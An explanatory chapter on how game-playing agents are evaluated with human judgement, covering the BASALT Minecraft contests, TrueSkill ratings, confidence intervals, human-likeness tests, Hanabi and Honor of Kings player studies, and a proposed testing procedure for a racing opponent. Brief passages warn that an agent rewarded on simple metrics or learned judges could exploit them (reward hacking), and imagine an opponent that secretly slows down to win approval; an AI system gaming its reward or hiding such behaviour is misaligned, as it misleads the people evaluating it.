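A number called the seed determines the landscape of a Minecraft world. The organisers ran every agent on the same small set of seeds, then showed judges two videos of different agents attempting the same task in the same world, so that neither agent could look better merely because it had started beside a cave. Judges chose the agent that did the task better or called a draw.

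In 2021 the judges were a small group of contractors. For 2022, the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). Applicants needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and had to pass a quiz about Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player. Judges had to justify their choice in each comparison in at least 100 characters. The organisers read these reasons and rejected 417 answers, for example because the text was irrelevant or copied, leaving 3,049 answers from 65 people. Milani and colleagues found that the written reasons helped substantially in spotting careless judges, and they recommend asking for them.

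The judges earned $3.75 per comparison, which took about five minutes on average. The organisers spent $14,849 in total, or about $4.87 for each answer they kept. A studio could afford this for a few candidate agents, but not for every version that training produces.

### How TrueSkill turns comparisons into ratings

The organisers turned the comparisons into ratings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present the system in *TrueSkill* as a generalisation of Elo ratings. For each agent, it stores a current estimate of skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. A new agent starts with a μ of 25 and a σ of about 8.3.

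The system assumes that an agent's performance in a match is its skill plus some random noise, and that the better performance wins. The noise has a standard deviation β of about 4.2. When agent *i* beats agent *j* and draws are impossible, the update for the winner, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is

new μᵢ = μᵢ + (σᵢ² ÷ c) × v
new σᵢ² = σᵢ² × [1 − (σᵢ² ÷ c²) × v × (v + t)]

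where c = √(2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²) and t = (μᵢ − μⱼ) ÷ c. The factor v is the height of the standard bell curve at t, divided by the area under the curve to the left of t. It is small when the favourite wins and large when the result is a surprise. The loser's rating falls by the same formula, using its own uncertainty.

Suppose a judge compares two new agents. Here c is about 13.2, t is 0 and v is about 0.80, so the winner's rating rises to 29.2 and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both uncertainties shrink from 8.3 to 7.2. The winner now has an estimated 76% chance of beating the same opponent again. If it does, it gains only 1.8 points, but if the other agent wins, that agent gains 5.7.

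TrueSkill counts a match as a draw if the two performances differ by less than a set margin, which is larger when draws are more common. The margin is about 2.3 points if equally skilled agents draw 30% of the time, and about 7.6 if they draw 80% of the time. A draw pulls two different ratings closer together, but it carries little information when most matches end that way.

The uncertainty also helps choose which videos to show next. In 2022 the software picked the pair of agents whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty most. Herbrich and colleagues point out that matches are most informative when the result is hardest to predict, so judges don't spend much time confirming that a good agent beats a very weak one.

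TrueSkill places all agents on a single scale, as the Bradley–Terry model does, so it can't represent circular preferences either. The contests at least rated each task separately. To combine the tasks, the organisers subtracted the task's average rating from each agent's rating, divided by the standard deviation of the task's ratings, and averaged the four scores. They never divided by less than 1, to avoid magnifying meaningless differences. For example, if all the agents were equally bad at building houses and their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2, dividing by 0.2 would have turned a rating 0.1 above the average into a score of 0.5.

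### Preference learning in the 2022 results

The table gives the average scores for some of the players in the 2022 contest:

| Player | How it worked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | Played the game | 2.43 |
| First human expert | Played the game | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winner | Scripts and trained detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second place | Copied people's actions from similar situations | 0.13 |
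| Organisers' baseline | Plain imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and preference learning | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then preference learning | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Pressed buttons at random | −1.35 |

GoUp's team noticed that all four tasks begin with walking around and looking for something, such as a cave, an animal or flat ground. They labelled thousands of images by hand to train networks to recognise these targets, and used a model trained on human play to move the agent. A finite state machine switched between the parts. To build a house, the agent followed fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and door.

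KAIROS and KABasalt both won research prizes for their ideas. Both learned a reward from people's comparisons, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, and scored slightly below plain imitation. Their scores are only weak evidence against preference learning.

The differences are tiny, to begin with. KAIROS scored higher than plain imitation on caves and houses and lower on waterfalls and pens.

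Both systems also had to be trainable on all four tasks within a total of four days on a single Nvidia K80 graphics processor, using at most ten hours of human feedback. The organisers retrained the finalists' agents from their code within these limits to check that the results were reproducible. If a training comparison took as long as one in the final judging, ten hours would allow about 117 comparisons, or 29 per task. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 for a single Atari game. Shorter clips would allow more comparisons, but a judge can't tell much about a house from a two-second clip of an agent building it.

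KABasalt was also unfinished, and the team was still adding features after the contest. Its main contribution was to make OpenAI's VPT, a large model trained on Minecraft videos, work with existing software for imitation and reinforcement learning.

Finally, a contest compares whole systems. The results don't show what preference learning contributed, because they include no test of the same agent trained with and without it. They also don't show which part of GoUp's system produced its lead, because its scripts, detectors and movement model all differed from the other teams'.

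The KAIROS team had won the 2021 contest with a state machine, hand-written behaviours and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. In 2022 it chose to train its agent from feedback, as the contest intended, and came ninth among the 11 teams in the published ranking. A studio that needs a working agent by a fixed date should probably take scripting seriously, at least for behaviour that designers can break down into steps.

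In 2021, NotYourRL, which placed third, examined the effect of its reward model separately. The team ran out of time to collect human comparisons, so it had a program label the clips. The program ranked people's play above the agent's, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but using it to train the agent brought no visible improvement, so the team submitted the version trained by imitation alone. A model could learn to recognise human players from these labels without learning what makes a good waterfall.

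### What a draw can mean

Milani and colleagues report that 80% of the answers in 2021 were draws. In 2022 the overall share was 37%, with 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% each for pens and houses.

The agents had improved, which should have made differences easier to see. In 2022 teams could start from VPT, which could already navigate the landscape, so the agents differed mainly in whether they placed blocks and acted coherently. But the judges had also changed, and Milani and colleagues accept that this may explain the drop. Contractors who compare videos all day may call a draw more readily than people who have to write a reason for each answer. The share of draws also depends on which pairs the software selects, because closely matched agents draw more often.

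A draw can mean that both agents did well, that both failed, or that the judge could not tell. Parts of the 2022 form added to this ambiguity. On the question of which player had taken the better picture of a waterfall, for example, judges were told to choose "Draw" if neither had taken one. A studio should offer separate answers for "both acceptable" and "neither acceptable", because they call for opposite decisions about whether to release the agent.

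### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose that judges compare a new racing opponent with the old one 100 times, never call a draw, and prefer the new one 60 times. The true rate at which people would prefer it could still be quite different from 60%. A common way to calculate the range of plausible values is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share of wins, n is the number of comparisons and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 100, this gives (0.619 ± 0.098) ÷ 1.038, or about 50% to 69%. The new opponent is probably better, but only just, and it might be better by almost nothing.

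Now suppose that 80 of the 100 comparisons are draws and the new opponent wins 12 of the other 20. It still wins 60% of the decisive comparisons, but the interval is 39% to 78%, so the old opponent might be better. The studio should report the draws as well as the 60%, because the most useful result of the test may be that four judges in five see no difference.

To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side of 60%, the studio needs roughly 370 decisive comparisons. At the 2022 draw rate, it would have to collect about 590 comparisons in total, which would cost about $2,900 at the contest's prices. At the 2021 draw rate, it would need about 1,850, which would cost about $9,000.

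These calculations also assume that the comparisons are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 100 comparisons come from ten judges who all watch the same ten pairs of videos, one pair per race track. If the judges always agree, the result is equivalent to six wins on ten tracks, and the interval is 31% to 83%. Adding judges would measure opinion of those ten races more precisely, but more races are needed to learn how the opponent usually drives.

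The BASALT contests had the same problem. In 2021, a public leaderboard ranked the agents while teams were still working on them, but it used so few comparisons that its ranking was completely different from the final one. The final ranking used thousands of comparisons, but Shah and colleagues still thought that repeating the evaluation might reorder the top three teams, whose scores were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55.

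### A high rating does not mean an agent is good enough

As with rewards learned from clips, adding a constant, such as ten points, to every agent's skill rating leaves every predicted result unchanged. Ratings therefore show how the agents in a group compare with each other, but not whether any of them can do the task. Shah and colleagues warn that the scores have no meaning outside the group of agents compared, so they can't be used to compare one year's contest with the next.

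A later study shows how much this matters. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, report success rates for several of the 2022 entries and for their own agent, Mirror:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
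| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain imitation | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

UniTeam had the second-best score for building houses in the 2022 contest, even though its success rate for houses is 0%, because almost no team could build one. GoUp's contest score was slightly higher for waterfalls (1.21) than for houses (1.11), but it succeeded at houses far more often. KAIROS did no better than plain imitation on any task, which again suggests that its preference learning added little, though this evidence comes from the same 2022 system.

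The agents' percentages all match whole numbers of successes in 11 attempts, and *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) lists 11 test worlds for each task. If each agent had one attempt per world, Mirror found a cave in nine worlds and UniTeam in seven. The 95% intervals for their success rates would then be about 52% to 95% and 35% to 85%, so we can't tell from the table which agent is better at finding caves.

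For comparison, the contest included human experts and an agent that pressed buttons at random. The experts, two of the organisers, played in the same worlds as the agents, and their scores showed that the winner was still far from expert play. The random agent provided a lower reference point. It can also be used to check the judges, since a judge who often prefers random button presses to competent play is probably not paying attention.

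A studio can use recordings in the same way. If every round of judging includes the same videos of play that the designer has accepted, the studio can compare this month's agent with last month's even if all the other agents have changed. These reference videos shouldn't always show expert play, since a champion's laps would set the wrong target for an opponent meant for ordinary players.

The studio also needs to judge whether each attempt is acceptable by itself, and compare the share that pass with the pass mark in its brief. This takes more attempts than people tend to expect. When all n attempts succeed, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n ÷ (n + 3.84), so an agent that passes in all 11 worlds may still have a true success rate as low as 74%. To show that the rate is at least 90%, it would have to pass 35 times out of 35, each time in a new world.

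Milani and colleagues chose comparisons for BASALT because they thought single videos would be hard to score. One judge might give half marks for half a house while another gives none. This difficulty applies mainly to marks out of ten, since judges can more easily agree on yes-or-no questions such as whether a pen has a gate.

### Asking judges finer questions

The 2022 judges in fact answered questions of both kinds. BEDD, short for BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, contains all 3,049 of their overall verdicts and reasons along with their answers to more specific questions, nearly 28,000 comparison points in all. For the waterfall, the form asked:

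- Did this player create a waterfall?
- Did the video end with the player looking at it?
- Which player moved more efficiently?
- Which chose the better location?
- Which took the better picture?
- Which seemed more human-like?

The first two questions had a yes-or-no answer for each video, and the rest compared the two players. There were six yes-or-no questions for the pen, including whether animals could escape and whether it held only one kind of animal.

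These answers can show what is wrong with an agent. GoUp came closer than the other agents to creating waterfalls as often as people did, but the judges rated its location and picture poorly. A program that only checked for flowing water would have missed these faults. In the cave task, GoUp was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places likely to have caves, but it struggled to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect the problem is its cave detector, which is much more useful for an engineer to know than a score of 0.31.

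The judges' written reasons also show that an agent can win a comparison without following all the instructions. The instructions asked for a house in the style of the village, and one judge preferred a player who had built a house from the wrong type of block. The verdict was fair because the other player had done worse.

There is less evidence about individual agents than the size of the dataset suggests. The published breakdown by question covers six players: the two experts, GoUp, UniTeam, the imitation baseline and the random agent. It uses 394 comparisons spread over 15 pairs of players and four tasks, an average of fewer than seven for each pair on each task. The researchers also recorded nothing about the judges' backgrounds, so nobody can check whether tastes differed between groups. They acknowledge that "human-like" is vague, since a beginner and an expert both play like humans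 but not like each other.

Milani and colleagues expect the random agent to score poorly on everything except causing the least harm to the village, because an agent that achieves nothing seldom breaks anything. Questions about harm have this weakness, so they only make sense for attempts that also completed the task. A racing opponent that parked at the side of the road would likewise have few collisions.

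BEDD also includes almost 14,000 recordings of people doing the tasks. Developers can use them to see how long people take and how often they click to place a block. Such numbers can reveal some failures. For example, an agent that places no blocks cannot have built a house. The researchers recommend watching these numbers during training but warn against rewarding them, because that could lead to reward hacking.

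A new team can compare its agent's videos with stored videos of 17 players, including the two human experts. It has to pay people to judge the new agent, but not to compare the old players again. The researchers hope that others will use the data to build automatic judges that provide a quick check during development but don't replace human judges.

### How researchers judge Minecraft agents now

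Much of the newer research measures success at tasks with a definite end. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) tests agents on mining blocks, killing creatures, and crafting and smelting items. *OpenHA* (2025) uses nearly 1,000 tasks, each attempted at least three times in different worlds, and reports the success rate and the number of steps. Testing so many tasks gives a good picture of an agent's general ability, but as few as three attempts can't measure its success at any one task precisely. An agent that succeeds in all three attempts could have a true success rate as low as 44%.

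Building is harder to check automatically. In *VoyagerVision* (2025), an agent attempted five simple structures, such as a wall and a pyramid, ten times each. A model in the system judges whether the agent has succeeded, and the researchers printed the true number of successes next to the model's count where that count was wrong. *MineCEraft* (2026) tests language models as construction engineers and uses the record of their actions to identify every block they place or remove, so the evaluation doesn't depend on what a video shows.

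In *MineExplorer* (2026), people watch the videos to check the test. They first rate whether the scene suits the task and look for missing steps. Then they mark whether the agent reached each milestone and rate how well it carried out the task overall. The researchers compare these judgements with the scores from their automatic rules. A studio could check its own measurements the same way, for example by having people watch a sample of the races that a program had marked as clean.

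Ryu and colleagues tested their agent, Mirror, on the BASALT tasks. Mirror uses a video model, trained on recordings of people playing, to predict what the screen of a player doing the task would show next. A second network learns by trial and error which keys and mouse movements produce the predicted screen. After only five hours of play, and with no reward function, Mirror had the best success rate on the cave task among agents trained without recordings of people's key presses. A version trained with such recordings did slightly better, at 91%.

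Neither version could build a pen or a house. Mirror succeeded at waterfalls 36% of the time, the same as GoUp's scripts, but the task was to make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture. Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror's waterfalls as diverse and similar to those people make. A success rate doesn't measure which agent's waterfalls people would find more beautiful. People comparing paired videos, as in 2022, could have judged that directly.

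## Testing whether players prefer the trained agents

The BASALT judges only had to watch the agents, whereas players have to share a game with them. A test with players can measure at least four things:

- **Human-likeness:** whether people can tell the agent's play from a person's.
- **Enjoyment:** how much people like playing with or against the agent.
- **Willingness to play again:** whether people choose the agent when they could have another one.
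- **Results:** scores, win rates and times.

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. A racing opponent that rams everyone at the first corner may be human-like but no fun to race against. One that lets the player win may be fun at first but become dull within days. The extra playing time in the PUBG study, for example, didn't show whether people liked how the bots behaved.

### Telling an agent from a person

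In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) measured human-likeness by adapting the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell which of two respondents is a machine. Their judges watched pairs of short videos from an action game and chose the video they thought was more likely to show a human player. In some pairs, a person controlled the character in one video and an agent controlled the character in the other, with both running to the same place on the map.

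The researchers tested two agents, neither of which learned from human feedback. Both received rewards for getting closer to the goal and reaching it, and penalties for wasting time or falling off the map. The "symbolic" agent took a few numbers as input, such as the distance to the goal. The "hybrid" agent also took a coarse image showing how far away things were.

Sixty Microsoft employees acted as judges, 30 for each agent. On average, they correctly identified the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one. But when they compared the two agents directly, they judged the hybrid more human-like 78% of the time in one group and 62% in the other. The hybrid was therefore easier to tell from a person, even though it seemed more human than the symbolic agent. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the other videos a judge has seen may affect the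 judgement. A studio that wants its agent to pass for a person should compare it with people, not just with earlier agents.

They also trained programs to do the judging. The best distinguished people from agents 85% of the time, but all were poor at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like. The researchers advise against using these programs as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit them.

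*Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with a third agent. The researchers had seen the first two agents swing the camera wildly, run into walls and sometimes move too slowly, so they added a penalty for each fault and gave the new agent finer control over turning. Its behaviour therefore reflects the researchers' judgement, but it did not learn from human feedback either.

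| Agent | Number of judges | How often the median judge picked the person |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% |
| With the extra penalties and finer turning | 92 | 50% |

All three agents learned to reach the goal in about 60 steps, so their results would not have revealed this difference.

Each judge saw six pairs. The median judge got five right with the first two agents and three right with the new one, which is what guessing would give on average. The researchers count an agent as passing if the 95% interval for the median includes 50%. This rule makes passing too easy in a small study, because the intervals are wider. Milani and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 50 of the 92 judges at random, and the new agent still passed every time.

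The choice of videos is a bigger worry. Everyone who judged a given agent saw the same six pairs, and the human videos differed from one agent's test to the next. If the people shown in the new agent's test happened to move less smoothly, that agent would have looked more human by comparison.

In a sample of 395 explanations of their choices, the judges most often mentioned smooth movement, responses to the surroundings and whether the character seemed to be heading somewhere. Accurate judges tended to treat smooth movement as a sign of a person, while less accurate judges more often treated it as a sign of a machine, perhaps because they expected a machine to move perfectly. Experience with games made no detectable difference to accuracy. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since judges were about as sure of their answers with the new agent as with the symbolic one.

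Many judges may also have misread the question, which asked who moved more like a human would in the real world. Of the 53 explanations that the researchers checked, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, only two were clearly about real life, and the other 40 were ambiguous. A studio should tell judges which kind of movement it means, because a test player ought to move like someone holding a controller, while a villager ought to move like someone who lives in the village.

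These studies didn't measure enjoyment. For that, people have to play with the agents.

### A partner that scores well and annoys people

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five piles of cards in order. Each player can see the partner's cards but not their own, and may give only a limited number of hints, so success depends on guessing why the partner did something. The highest possible score is 25.

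In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021), 29 people played three games with each of two AI partners, SmartBot and Other-Play. SmartBot follows hand-written rules. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, without human feedback, using a method designed to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The players didn't know which partner was which, and the researchers varied the order.

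Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners, but players clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. Mental effort was the only comparison without a clear winner. Some players reported little effort with Other-Play because they had given up on it. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one complained.

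With only 29 players, the study could have missed a real difference in score, but individual cases also suggest that players' preferences did not simply follow their scores. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play and had higher totals over three games with it than with SmartBot, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

The 19 players who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play more harshly than the ten novices did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when a partner behaves unpredictably. A studio that tested such a partner only on beginners could miss the problem.

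A larger study by the same team shows that players sometimes rate learned partners highly. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 241 people with two agents from a pool of eight, for four games per agent. The players rated each partner on teamwork, trust and predictability. Some of the highest ratings went to Off-Belief agents, which were trained by reinforcement learning to play from the information in the game instead of private conventions. These agents did not learn from human feedback either.

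Players in the new study rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally. The paper describes this as largely agreeing with the earlier study, although players in 2021 had clearly preferred SmartBot. Most of the 2021 players were experienced, and the novices among them also rated the two agents about equally, so a different mix of players might explain the change.

The team's score was again only weakly related to how players rated the teamwork. The correlation was 0.20 when an agent that played at random was left out, so score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The relationship was this weak even though players earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them a good reason to value a partner who scored well.

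Obvious blunders seem to have annoyed people more. Players could press a button whenever they thought a partner's move was questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% were for cards the agent should have known it couldn't play. The study also calculates that throwing away a card known to be playable lowers the teamwork rating by nine points for each percentage point rise in how often it happens. That figure is shaky, because only the random agent made this blunder more than about 0.5% of the time.

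### Teammates trained to help

Honor of Kings is a commercial game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play as teammates who try to help players reach their own goals. They first asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. The players most often chose winning, a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score, taking part in the action, having highlight moments and collecting resources, with the MVP score getting more votes than winning.

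The researchers wrote a reward for each of the four personal goals. They started with Wukong, an existing agent trained to win, and first added these rewards to its original reward. In simulated matches, the resulting agent won far less often and followed the player around for the whole game, because being nearby earned it rewards for things the player would have done anyway.

Their solution was to reward only the difference the agent makes:

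human gain = what the player can expect after the agent's action − what the player could expect with the original agent

Suppose a player playing with the original agent could expect to collect five units of resources. If the new agent leaves a monster for the player and the expected total rises to seven, the gain is two. If it only follows the player and the total stays at five, the gain is zero. The algorithm encourages actions with a large positive gain, while also training the agent to win.

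During training, a program that imitated human play stood in for the player. People influenced the agent through the survey and, indirectly, through that program, but they didn't compare clips or give feedback on what the agent did.

The 30 players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, then played 20 matches each. In each match, the player teamed up with four copies of either Wukong or the new agent, without knowing which, and rated the match from 1 to 5.

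| Players and teammates | Matches won | MVP score | Gaming experience | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30%, with Wukong | 34% | 7.44 | 2.40 | 2.65 |
| Top 30%, with the new agent | 30% | 9.10 | 4.01 | 3.95 |
| Top 1%, with Wukong | 52% | 8.86 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| Top 1%, with the new agent | 46.7% | 10.28 | 4.22 | 4.19 |

Both groups liked the new agent much better, although they won slightly less often with it. If each group played half its 300 matches with each agent, the drop in wins is small enough to be chance, but simulated matches also showed a slight drop. The improvement in ratings was more than a point on a five-point scale, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

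But the test favoured the new agent in two ways. The instructions told everybody that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, which would make Wukong seem to be failing at its job. The people who rated the agents had also chosen the goals, so the new agent suited them in particular, and other players might want something else.

On the gaming experience scale, a 3 meant close to playing with human teammates. The new agent scored a 4, which suggests that people liked it better than human teammates. But none of the matches included human teammates, so people were comparing the agent with their memories of playing with them.

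### Player studies since 2025

Newer studies of trained opponents are mostly small. In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), a language model chose opponents for a fighting game from a collection of trained agents. Players reported enjoying these opponents more than ones chosen at random from the same collection. Only six people took part, so the researchers didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

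*Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025) trained opponents for a turn-based strategy game on recordings of people playing. Six players each faced an opponent trained on their own recordings, and six others faced one trained on somebody else's. This is a good design because the groups differ only in whose play the opponent copies. But with six people in each group, the study could distinguish only a very large difference in satisfaction from chance.

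Players' beliefs about an opponent can also affect how much they enjoy the game. In *Game AI Not Fun?*, Ito (2026) reviewed 20 studies and combined the results of nine. People enjoyed playing against computer opponents less than against human ones, with a medium to large difference. If a studio compares its new agent with human players, some of the difference in enjoyment may be unrelated to how well the agent behaves.

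None of the agents that people played with in these studies learned from preference comparisons:

| Agent | What people contributed to its training |
|---|---|
| Other-Play and Off-Belief in Hanabi | No feedback |
| Teammates in Honor of Kings | A survey of goals, and a program that imitated human play |
| Opponents in *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* | Recordings of their own play |

The playhouse sessions used feedback from people and tested agents live with them, but in a research environment. Recent research appears to contain no direct test of whether players of a commercial game prefer an agent trained on preference comparisons. Studios may have run such tests without publishing them.

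*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Electronic Arts used trained agents for automated testing of *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space*. This testing doesn't show whether people would want to play with the agents.

### A procedure for testing with players

Suppose a studio has trained a racing opponent on preference comparisons and wants to know whether players prefer it to the scripted one already in the game. It could proceed as follows:

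1. **Match the difficulty.** Adjust both opponents until players of similar speed win about equally often. Otherwise, players may simply prefer the one they can beat.
2. **Recruit new players.** People who labelled clips for training already have their tastes built into the reward, so their approval says little about anyone else's. Measure the new players' lap times and sort them into skill groups before the test.
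3. **Hide which opponent is which.** Call them A and B, and have half the players start with each. The person running the session shouldn't know either. There is no need to pretend that either opponent is human.
4. **Repeat the sessions.** Have everyone race both opponents on several days, and decide beforehand that the last session will count.
5. **Ask separate questions.** After each session, players rate enjoyment, fairness and, if the brief requires it, human-likeness. Then they choose which opponent to race next, and they really do race it.
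6. **Show the designer the same races.** The designer judges a random sample and every incident that players complained about, without knowing the players' ratings or which opponent is driving.

The order in which players meet the agents matters because people improve during a test. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores were higher in the second set of games, whichever partner came second. If the trained agent always came last, some of the benefit of the players' practice would look like a benefit of the agent's training.

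Players may like an opponent at first merely because it does something new, so repeated sessions help show whether the preference lasts. Suppose 70% of players chose the trained opponent after the first session, but only 61%, 54% and 53% did after the next three. Testers who stopped after the first session would have seen a clear success. Preference can also grow over time if a teammate's habits take time to learn. The 2025 Hanabi study left out the first game with each agent, which gives players time to settle in, but one game is too short for novelty to wear off. Even the 20 matches in Honor of Kings, at 10 to 20 minutes each, amount to only about five hours of play.

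The studio also has to track players who drop out. If 60 players start and 40 finish, and 26 of those 40 choose the trained opponent, then 65% of those who finished prefer it. But if the other 20 left because they disliked that opponent, only 26 of the original 60, or 43%, prefer it. The studio should ask players why they left.

The studio should report each skill group's choices separately, since a pooled total can hide a group that dislikes the new opponent. Each group also needs enough votes to give a reliable result on its own. If the new opponent gets 14 of a group's 20 votes, the true share of players who prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

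The questions should suit the kind of agent. For teammates, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, developed with data from 409 people. Some of them played Hanabi with a human, a rule-based agent and a learned one. For an opponent, the studio could use a button like the one in the Hanabi study to let players mark a move as unfair. But Milani and colleagues warn that judging during play can distract people from the game, or become a game in itself. It would be safer to let players mark incidents on a replay after the race.

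### When designers and players disagree

Suppose the trained opponent defends the inside of corners very firmly, and the designer approves but many players call it unfair. The studio should first check whether the designer and the players disagree about what happened or about what is acceptable. It can show them the same incidents and ask a factual question, such as whether the opponent left a car's width of room, before asking whether the move was fair.

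If the designer and the player give different factual answers, the cause may be their different points of view. The designer, watching from above, can see a gap that the player couldn't see from the driver's seat. The opponent may then need to leave more room or signal its intentions earlier, even though its driving was technically correct.

If the designer and the players agree about the facts, their disagreement is about the brief. The agent does what the designer intended, but the players don't like it. Training longer on the same labels would only produce more of the same driving. The designer can change the brief and collect new comparisons, or keep the firm style as an option for players who want it. If the complaints come mainly from one skill group, an option is probably better than a compromise.

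Players may also like something the designer rejects. An opponent that secretly slows down on the last lap might get excellent ratings from people who haven't noticed. If the brief forbids this, the agent has failed, however popular it is. If the brief doesn't mention it, the studio should tell some players what the opponent was doing and ask them to rate it again. If they still like it, the designer has a reason to reconsider, but may still decide it's wrong for this game.

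Sometimes the designer approves of the trained opponent, but players have no preference between it and the scripted one. The studio then has evidence that the trained opponent is acceptable, but not that players gained anything from the training. Unless the trained opponent is cheaper to maintain, the studio might as well keep the scripted one, whose rules a designer can read and change.
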